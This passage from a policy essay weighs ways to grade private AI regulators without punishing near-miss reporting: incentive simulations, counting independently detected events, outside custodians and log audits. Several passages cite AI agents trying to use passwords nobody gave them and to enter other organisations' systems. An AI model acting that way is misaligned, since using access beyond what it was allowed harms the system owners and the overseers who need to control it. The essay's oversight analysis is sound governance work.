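- **Under the bounty,** a good regulator deters all its clients, has nobody to catch and loses 1. A poor regulator breaks even, so regulators stop investing and developers become unsafe again.
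- **Under the vigilant incentive,** a good regulator collects 1.2 and keeps 0.2 after its costs. A poor regulator misses the unsafe developers, forfeits the payment and ends up with nothing, so investing pays.

Bova and colleagues then simulated regulators and developers that tended to copy their more successful rivals. The bounty had almost no effect on their behaviour. The vigilant incentive led many, but not all, regulators to invest.

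Grading regulators higher for finding more near misses would resemble the bounty, because a regulator that prevented near misses would lose its reward. Grading them higher for finding fewer would be worse, because it would reward them for not looking. Following the vigilant incentive would probably mean letting regulators keep their licences unless someone finds serious events they should have caught.

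The model is a limited guide to near-miss reporting. It concerns detecting unsafe developers and does not include voluntary reports. In the model, the government pays the incentive, whereas developers would normally pay under SB 813. The model also assumes that the government can find out what the regulator missed, and Bova and colleagues stress that this requires the government to have strong monitoring of its own.

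### Counting only what others detect

A licensing authority could leave voluntary reports out of the grade and count only near misses that somebody detected independently. Reporting would then no longer affect the score, so s would drop out of the developer's calculation. In the example, the developer would report the near miss however likely its discovery was.

The evidence could come from the authority's own search of developers' logs, or from organisations whose systems an agent tried to enter. In the password example, the customer's server would also have recorded the failed login. Public material outside the developer's control can also help. *Deviant Machines* describes a dataset that the research group Transluce built from such material. The dataset moved the date of the agents' earliest known activity from May 2026 back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

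However, many near misses leave no trace outside the developer, and the developer's own records may not reveal everything. *Deviant Machines* reports that Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of four incidents. A grade that relied on outside traces would be easier on developers that kept their agents on internal systems. Keeping agents there might sometimes reflect better safety, but it could also hide serious near misses.

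The authority would also have to avoid using voluntary reports as tips. If a developer reported the failed login and the authority then searched that week's logs and counted what it found, reporting would still hurt the score. The FAA's rule on NASA's reports addresses a similar problem by covering both the reports and information officials derive from them.

### Grading how regulators handle reports

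Another option is to grade what a private regulator does after it receives a report. The authority could pick 20 reports at random and check how soon the regulator investigated, whether the developer fixed the cause, and whether the regulator warned its other clients. For the failed login, for example, the authority could check whether the regulator had told its other clients to search their old code for passwords.

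*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates incident-reporting arrangements in a similar way. It checks whether there is an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, explicit coverage of near misses or other precursors, and a formal way to share information. It also checks for published records of officials receiving or handling specific incidents since 2024. None of these measures improves when people report fewer incidents.

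The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, takes a comparable approach in its index of AI developers. An edition covering evidence up to October 2025 examines developers' procedures for reporting serious incidents, their commitments to notify governments, their public reports and their sharing of information with other companies. It lists OpenAI's regular reports on malicious use as evidence of transparency, whereas grading on precursor counts could penalize similar disclosures.

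But these reports mostly describe criminals and foreign governments misusing OpenAI's models, which is less embarrassing for OpenAI than admitting that its own agents misbehaved. The institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

Grading regulators on how they handle reports reduces the incentive to hide them but does not remove it. A regulator with three simple reports can handle all of them perfectly, while one with 300 will probably make mistakes. A regulator may therefore discourage its clients from reporting complicated cases. The authority could partly correct for this by comparing how regulators handle reports of similar difficulty. The grade would also be weak evidence of whether a regulator's clients had become safer.

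### Sending voluntary reports to a separate custodian

The authority could avoid ever receiving the voluntary reports by having engineers and developers send them to a custodian with no say over licences, as pilots send theirs to NASA. NIST, which already invites developers to share information about near misses, is one candidate. The custodian would publish lessons and warnings without saying how many reports came from each private regulator's clients.

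Letting engineers report directly to an outside body would also reduce the number of steps at which a report can be stopped. In the earlier example, engineers passed on 90% of the near misses they noticed, but only 58% got past the developer and the private regulator. Engineers might send fewer reports to an outside body than to their own managers, but executives and lawyers could no longer stop a report just by keeping it inside the company. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would send mandatory incident reports to the official who licenses the verifiers.

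Like NASA, a custodian could not order repairs, and reports would be hard to de-identify with so few developers. The custodian might also learn about a serious danger that the private regulator had missed, so the rules would need to specify when it could break confidentiality, for example to warn people whose systems an agent was about to damage. If the exception were too broad, engineers would have little reason to trust the custodian.

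Keeping near-miss reports out of grading protects them from distortion, but leaves the authority with less evidence for its grades. It would still need another way to find out which private regulators were doing badly.

### Checking reports against logs

Auditors could estimate the reporting share directly. They would search a random sample of a developer's logs for near misses using a fixed rule, such as flagging every attempt by an agent to use a password that nobody had given it. They would then check which of these the developer had noticed, and how many of those it had reported.

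Suppose the auditors find 50 near misses that A's clients noticed and 50 that B's clients noticed. A's clients reported 30 of theirs, and B's clients reported 15. The estimated reporting shares are 60% and 30%, each with a margin of error of roughly 13 or 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to conclude that B's clients report a smaller share of the near misses they notice.

Dividing the number of reports by the reporting share gives an estimate of 300 detected near misses for A and 400 for B, which reverses their original ranking. But given the margins of error, the true figure could be from about 245 to 390 for A and from 280 to 695 for B. These ranges overlap, so the sample cannot show with confidence whose clients had fewer near misses. An authority could more safely grade the reporting share and use the estimated totals only to decide where to investigate.

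Audits also raise q, the chance of discovering a concealed event. If auditors search 10% of the logs and recognise 80% of the near misses in them, q is 8%, just under the 10% needed for the developer in the example to report. Searching more than an eighth of the logs would raise q above 10%. Software may make that feasible, though people would still have to spend time checking doubtful cases.

This design seems to conflict with a separate custodian, because auditors need to know which events the developer reported. The custodian could resolve this by giving the developer a dated receipt that identifies the event, much like NASA's stamped strip. Auditors would ask for the receipt without reading the report, so the developer could write candidly and still prove that it had filed.

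The audit would measure only the kinds of near miss that auditors could find using its rule. Developers might report those reliably and withhold the rest. They could also argue that a sampled event was not a near miss, and a vague definition would make that dispute hard to resolve. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting with a narrow definition of reportable events, because broad ones have sometimes buried useful reports among unhelpful ones. An authority could begin with agents' use of passwords they were never given, and add other events once auditors could identify them consistently.
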